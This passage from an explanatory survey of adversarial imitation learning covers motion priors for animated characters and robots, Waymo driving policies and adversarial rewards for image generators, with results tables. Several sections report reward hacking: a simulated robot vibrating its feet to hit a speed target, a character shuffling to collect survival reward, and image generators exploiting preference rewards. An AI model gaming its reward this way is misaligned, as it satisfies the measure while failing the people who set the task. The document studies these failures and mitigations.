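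The case for preferences is clearest on tasks where the policy could surpass its demonstrators. Ibarz and colleagues trained policies that played Pong and Enduro better than people, which even perfect imitation could not have achieved. Their method beat pure imitation on eight of the nine games when the program supplied judgements. The imitation baseline was supervised and had no discriminator, so an adversarial method might have come closer to their results, but it would still have been trained to match human play.

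Surpassing the demonstrator isn't always necessary. A 3B model trained on answers by GPT-5 can improve a lot before the quality of those answers limits it, and a company might be happy with a system that writes as well as its best employees. When the model does need to surpass the demonstrator, a trainer can use demonstrations to reach a competent level and then collect preferences, as Ibarz and colleagues did. The judgements are also more useful at that stage, because people no longer have to compare two equally bad attempts.

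## Results on animated characters, robots, driving and image generation

In animation, the whole aim is often to make a simulated character move like the actor in the recordings. But the character may also have to do something the actor never did, such as walk up to a target and punch it. Peng and colleagues therefore developed adversarial motion priors (AMP), which gives equal weight to the discriminator's reward for style and a hand-written reward for the task.

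### Adversarial motion priors

AMP's discriminator learns to output 1 for movements from the recordings and −1 for the character's own. The style reward is

r = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

An ideal discriminator trained this way outputs (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are again the frequencies under the demonstrations and the policy. The character therefore earns a reward of 0.75 when the two frequencies are equal and close to 0 for movements the actors never made. The maximum reward is 1. Peng and colleagues chose this squared-error version because the usual loss gives the policy little guidance when the discriminator is very confident. They also needed a gradient penalty to keep training stable.

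The largest dataset contained 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running, about seven minutes in total. Nobody labelled the clips or specified when the character should use each one. When the task was to move at a given speed, the character walked at 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5. It scored 0.90 out of 1. With only walking clips the score was 0.46, because the character never learned to run, and with only running clips it was 0.63.

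The character could also combine movements from different clips. Trained on separate recordings of walking and punching, it learned to walk to a target and punch it, although no clip showed both. Trained on clips of people getting up from the ground, it learned to recover from falls, and when it fell forwards it tucked into a roll that was not in the data. It did less well on an obstacle course, where it scored 0.27, though the highest possible score may not be achievable on that task.

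Animators can also use motion tracking, which rewards the character for matching one recorded clip pose by pose. Tracking was more accurate than AMP on 18 of 20 single clips, even after Peng and colleagues corrected for differences in timing. Most of the gaps were small. In a cartwheel, for example, the average error in joint position was 3.9 centimetres with tracking and 6.7 with AMP. But tracking needs a hand-written measure of error, and with many clips it also needs a way to choose which one to follow.

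### Characters that ignore part of the data

AMP's best-known weakness is mode collapse, in which the policy imitates a few of the recorded motions and ignores the rest. Suppose half of the recordings show walking and half show running, but the policy only walks. An ideal discriminator would give a style reward of 0.56 for walking and 1.00 for running. But because the policy never tries running, it never receives the higher reward and can't learn that running would score better.

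AMP also failed to learn a front flip. The character shuffled forwards instead, which kept it from falling. The style reward is never negative, and on most tasks an episode ends when the character falls, so the policy was probably collecting the same kind of survival bonus that helped GAIL on Hopper. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from the discriminator's inputs, a character that was supposed to roll lay on the ground in a fixed pose.

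Xue Bin Peng, one of AMP's two lead authors, has since worked on two alternatives to it. The first is the adversarial differential discriminator (ADD), which Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) designed for animators who want an exact copy of a clip. They argue in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* that AMP can't guarantee this because it only matches the overall distribution of movements, so a policy can reorder a clip's segments or leave some out.

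ADD's discriminator takes as input a list of differences between the character and the recording at the same moment, such as the error in each joint's position and velocity. The only positive example is a list of zeros, which represents a perfect copy, and every list from the policy is a negative example. A gradient penalty makes the score rise gradually as the errors shrink. As the policy corrects some errors, the discriminator puts more weight on the ones that remain.

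Zhang and colleagues compared ADD with AMP and with DeepMimic, a tracking method whose reward has many hand-tuned weights. The table gives the average position error in metres:

| Motion | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.267 | 0.111 | 0.062 |
| Cartwheel | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Vaulting over boxes | 0.214 | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| Run | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Sideflip | 0.387 | 0.138 | 0.145 |
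| 91 minutes of mixed motions | 0.438 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

AMP's errors look worse here partly because its policy isn't told which moment of the clip to copy, so even a good flip is scored as poor if it comes at the wrong time. *MimicKit* (2025), which describes software for all three methods, says that AMP can still reproduce the general behaviour in a clip that it tracks poorly. It also says that the comparison leaves out a standard technique, ending an episode when the character's pose drifts too far from the recording. This usually makes tracking more accurate and consistent, so DeepMimic might have failed less often with it.

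ADD also had trouble with some motions. On the sideflip, the character learned to stand on the ground without completing the flip, yet its average error was close to DeepMimic's. On the run, it had trouble keeping up with the recorded position. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the body's position takes up only three numbers in a long list of errors, and the gradient penalty limits how much more weight the discriminator can give to those three.

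ADD's discriminator can't learn what good behaviour is, which is part of what makes discriminators useful. It only learns how to weigh errors, because ADD needs a known target at every moment. That works for copying a dance, and Zhang and colleagues also used ADD to combine 12 objectives for a simulated four-legged robot. It would not work for writing a poem, which has no single correct version to measure errors against. Even for copying motions, an adversary may not be the most efficient choice. The method in *Pose Distance Fields for Humanoid Robots* (2026) needed less practice than ADD on all nine clips tested and had lower errors on most of the hard ones.

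### A frozen reward that worked

The other alternative removes the adversary. AMP's discriminator has to train alongside every new policy, so the animator has to keep the recordings and repeat the training for each task. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discriminator with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise added to its training data. It trains this model on recordings once, freezes it, and uses it to reward policies on many tasks.

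To score a short clip x of the character's movement, they add random noise ε and ask the model to predict the noise. At a given noise level, the model's input is

√α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where α is smaller when there is more noise. If the clip resembles the recordings, the model can separate the movement from the noise and its prediction, ε̂, is accurate. The reward is

r = exp(−w × average of ‖ε̂ − ε‖²)

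where w is a constant and the average covers three noise levels. A lot of noise makes the score reliable even for clumsy movements unlike anything in the recordings, but hides fine detail. Less noise preserves the detail, but the model's predictions are then less reliable for unfamiliar movements. Mu and colleagues found that using the same three levels every time gave a steadier reward than picking one at random.

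They tested 12 walking styles, such as a zombie's or a chicken's, on a task in which the character has to reach a target. They also took finished discriminators from AMP, froze them, and trained new policies on them. A separate classifier judged whether each policy had the right style:

| Reward | Task score | Correct style |
|---|---|---|
| AMP, updated discriminator | 0.874 | 96.2% |
| AMP, frozen discriminator | 0.771 | 20.5% |
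| SMP, frozen diffusion model | 0.879 | 96.2% |

These results are strong evidence that a discriminator from the end of training makes a poor reward for a new policy, as the theory suggests. For the airplane style, the new policies did the task as well as the originals but never in that style. Results with the frozen discriminator varied a lot between runs, and it did occasionally work.

The diffusion model was also frozen, but on average it did as well as the updated discriminator, so freezing a reward isn't always a mistake. The diffusion model learned what the recordings look like at many levels of noise, while the discriminator learned only how they differ from one policy's movements. SMP did worse than AMP on skipping (65% against 98%) but better on walking with the hands between the legs (98% against 69%). These are short, familiar movements in a simulator, and the demonstrations covered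 them well (20 hours of recordings across 100 styles). A frozen model might be easier to exploit on tasks where more kinds of wrong behaviour look right.

### From simulation to a real four-legged robot

Robots are a harder test than animated characters because a policy can exploit simulator errors that don't exist in the real world. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to move the A1, a dog-sized robot, at a commanded speed and turning rate. When the reward covered only speed and turning rate, the simulated robot moved by vibrating its feet against the ground, which they judged too violent to try on the real robot.

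Engineers usually prevent such behaviour by adding more terms to the reward. The hand-written reward that Escontrela and colleagues used for comparison had 13 extra terms, including penalties for high torque, collisions and sudden changes in action. They replaced all 13 with AMP's discriminator, trained on 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd, adapted to the robot's body.

The table shows the results in simulation. The energy cost is the motors' mechanical power divided by the robot's weight times its speed:

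| Style reward | Speed when told 0.4 m/s | Speed when told 1.6 m/s | Energy cost at 0.4 m/s | Energy cost at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 1.61 | 14.03 | 5.18 |
| 13 hand-written terms | 0.41 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| AMP | 0.36 | 1.52 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

The vibrating policy followed the commanded speed best at most speeds, so the task score alone would have favoured the exploit. AMP's policy was the most efficient, though it consistently moved a little too slowly. The discriminator could reject vibration without anyone describing it, because dogs don't move that way.

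Escontrela and colleagues then ran the AMP policy on the real A1. The robot followed a route with sharp turns and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, even though the recordings didn't include those exact speeds. The researchers describe its gait in detail but don't report how many trials they ran or how often it fell. The policy trained with the 13-term reward seems to have worked on the robot too. The main benefits of the discriminator were therefore less work on the reward and lower energy use, rather than making the robot walk where a hand-written reward couldn't.

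The engineers still had to write the rewards for speed and turning and choose how much weight to give them relative to style. They also varied the simulated robot's mass, motor strength and friction with the ground, and pushed it at random during training, so that the policy would tolerate differences between the simulator and the real world. Training took 4 billion steps, equivalent to about four years of movement, which a single graphics processor simulated in 16 hours. The policy no longer learned on the real robot, so the discriminator wasn't used there.

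### Humanoids and robot arms

Engineers have since used AMP widely on humanoids. *RuN* (2025) traces its spread from animated characters to whole-body walking on humanoid robots, and *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) applies it to robots whose bodies must meet aesthetic requirements. Most recent papers still reward natural movement but change what the discriminator compares.

A single discriminator can't detect whether a movement suits the situation. A backwards step is natural, for example, but it is a bad way to avoid a ball coming from behind. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) sorts 90 recordings of people dodging into four groups by direction and trains a separate discriminator for each. At every step, the system uses the discriminator for the direction in which the robot should escape. This prevents the policy from earning a style reward for dodging the wrong way, but it requires labelled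 data and a designer who knows which categories matter.

*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) tries to avoid the labels. The method uses the policy's better-than-expected actions to learn which recorded movements fit each situation, and gives those recordings more weight. It can be added to either AMP or SMP, so the problem isn't specific to adversarial training. It also makes the style reward depend partly on the task reward, so a flaw in the task reward could affect both.

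A discriminator that receives only poses and velocities also can't detect the forces that keep a robot upright. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the discriminator the robot's momentum, the motion of its centre of mass and its contact forces with the ground. Human movement data doesn't include these measurements for a robot's body, so they calculated reference movements with an optimisation program. At an 80% success rate, the robot withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than with AMP, and it recovered in about half the time. But because the discriminator learns from calculated movements instead of human examples, its target is only as good as the program, which brings back some of the engineering that demonstrations were supposed to replace.

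Other groups have moved to frozen models. *RuN* uses a frozen generative model to supply the policy with reference movements, a method it calls generative motion priors, and reports that these are more natural and stable than movements learned with a discriminator. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) first trains a model to reproduce a large set of combat movements, partly to avoid mode collapse, and keeps a discriminator in a secondary role. The method worked on simulated humanoid robots, and the paper leaves tests on physical robots to future work.

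*Manipulate as Human* (2025) also used AMP to control a real robot arm, which completed the manipulation task it had trained on in simulation. The paper describes the arm's movements as smooth, accurate and energy-efficient, but its evidence is a sequence of photographs, which can't show how often the arm succeeded or how much energy it used.

Working robots show that the method can succeed, but not how often it does, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. They also seldom report how many reward weights or discriminator settings they tried first, which matters because adversarial training is sensitive to its settings. Comparisons within one paper, like the one on the A1, are more informative about the discriminator's contribution, though a team may put more effort into tuning its own method than the alternatives.

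### Driving in San Francisco

A driving policy that looks normal nearly all of the time still isn't good enough. In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on 10 million ten-second recordings from vehicles operated by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco. A separate program planned the route, and the policy controlled the car's movements along it.

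The simulator is differentiable, so the policy could learn directly from the discriminator's gradient, as an image generator does, instead of estimating it by trial and error. The gradient also passes back to earlier actions, so training accounts for how each action affects the car's position several seconds later. Each action specifies the change in the car's position and heading, which makes the gradient easy to compute. This model doesn't limit acceleration or turning, so the policy could choose movements that a real car can't make.

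They tested policies on 82,198 new recordings. The simulated car followed the same route as the recorded expert, and all other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. "Both" means training on the adversarial loss and on copying, with more weight on the adversarial part:

| Driver | Success | Left the route | Collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded expert | 98.62% | 1.07% | 0.05% | 0.26% |
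| Copying | 94.18% | 0.69% | 4.60% | 0.75% |
| Adversarial | 97.45% | 0.74% | 1.20% | 0.77% |
| Both | 98.22% | 0.69% | 0.77% | 0.37% |

Adversarial training reduced collisions by almost three quarters compared with copying, which is good evidence that letting a policy practise on its own mistakes helps even when the dataset is huge. Bronstein and colleagues point out that the best policy reached 99.6% of the expert's success rate. However, it collided 15 times as often as the expert, a serious difference that the success rate doesn't show because the policy also left the planned route less often. It collided in 0.77% of ten-second segments, or about once every 22 minutes.

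Neither collision rate applies directly to real roads. The expert's rate would mean a crash every five or six hours, so many of those collisions are probably false alarms, which can happen because the simulator treats vehicles as boxes. Some of the policy's collisions may be false alarms too, and others may have happened because the other cars couldn't react.

Adversarial training does little to teach a discriminator to detect rare accidents. If collisions were the only difference between the policy and the expert, even a perfect discriminator would classify only 50.4% of the segments correctly. It could give each collision a very low reward, but collisions would be rare in training, so learning to detect them would barely reduce its loss. A person would consider collisions far more important than small differences in lane position, but the adversarial objective gives them no extra weight.

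The policy also collided more often on routes the expert hadn't taken. In places with a choice of routes, the best policy collided in 0.67% of segments on the expert's route and 4.41% on a new one. Copying the expert did worse, at 4.94% and 11.09%. New routes are an unfair test when other cars only repeat their recorded movements, since a car that turns right where the expert went straight may drive into traffic that can't react to it. Bronstein and colleagues therefore replaced up to eight nearby road users with simulated ones that could react. In a set of busier scenes, this cut the best policy's collisions on new routes from 14.09% to 7.27%.

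The reactive road users had been trained with a similar mix of adversarial learning and copying. The method may suit simulated traffic better than the car itself, because the traffic should behave like ordinary drivers, including their habits and minor errors, while the car has to be safer than they are.

All of these tests took place in simulation. Bronstein and colleagues say that a real vehicle would need separate safety checks, and suggest that the policy could propose movements for those checks to accept or reject. They also suggest improving the policy with reinforcement learning and explicit rewards for safety. This would extend adversarial imitation as AMP does, by using the discriminator to reward ordinary behaviour and adding a hand-written reward for what matters most.

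### Adversarial rewards for images

Developers now train image generators with reinforcement learning, as they do language models. The reward might come from a preference model or a program that checks whether the image matches the prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators exploited both kinds of reward, learning in every setting to produce unrealistic details that scored highly. Combining several rewards reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

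A discriminator suits this problem because real photographs don't contain such details. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) compares an adversarial reward with Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to image generators without an adversary. The two methods scored about the same on the measures used for training. But the adversarial method won 70% of comparisons on image quality when the reward was PickScore, a preference model for images, and 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics when the reward was for writing text correctly in the image.

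This is a sensible test for reward hacking, because two generators with equal rewards can differ in qualities the reward doesn't measure. The adversarial version still had some bias. Training on PickScore tended to lower image quality, and training on written text slightly harmed aesthetics. The best results came from building the discriminator on DINO, a general image-recognition model, which suggests that the discriminator's prior training on images matters as well as its updates.

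*RAPID^3* (2025) trains a policy to speed up an image generator by skipping some of its computation. If a preference model supplied the only reward, the policy could exploit it by producing flawed images that still score well. The method therefore adds a discriminator that learns to tell the faster images from those the same generator makes with full computation. These full-computation images serve as the demonstrations, and the designers can produce as many as they like. Matching them is enough here, because the aim is to keep the original generator's quality with less computation. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) similarly adds a discriminator to a task reward for musical accompaniment. It updates the discriminator on a schedule that depends on the policy's recent adversarial rewards, because constant joint updates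 made learning less stable.
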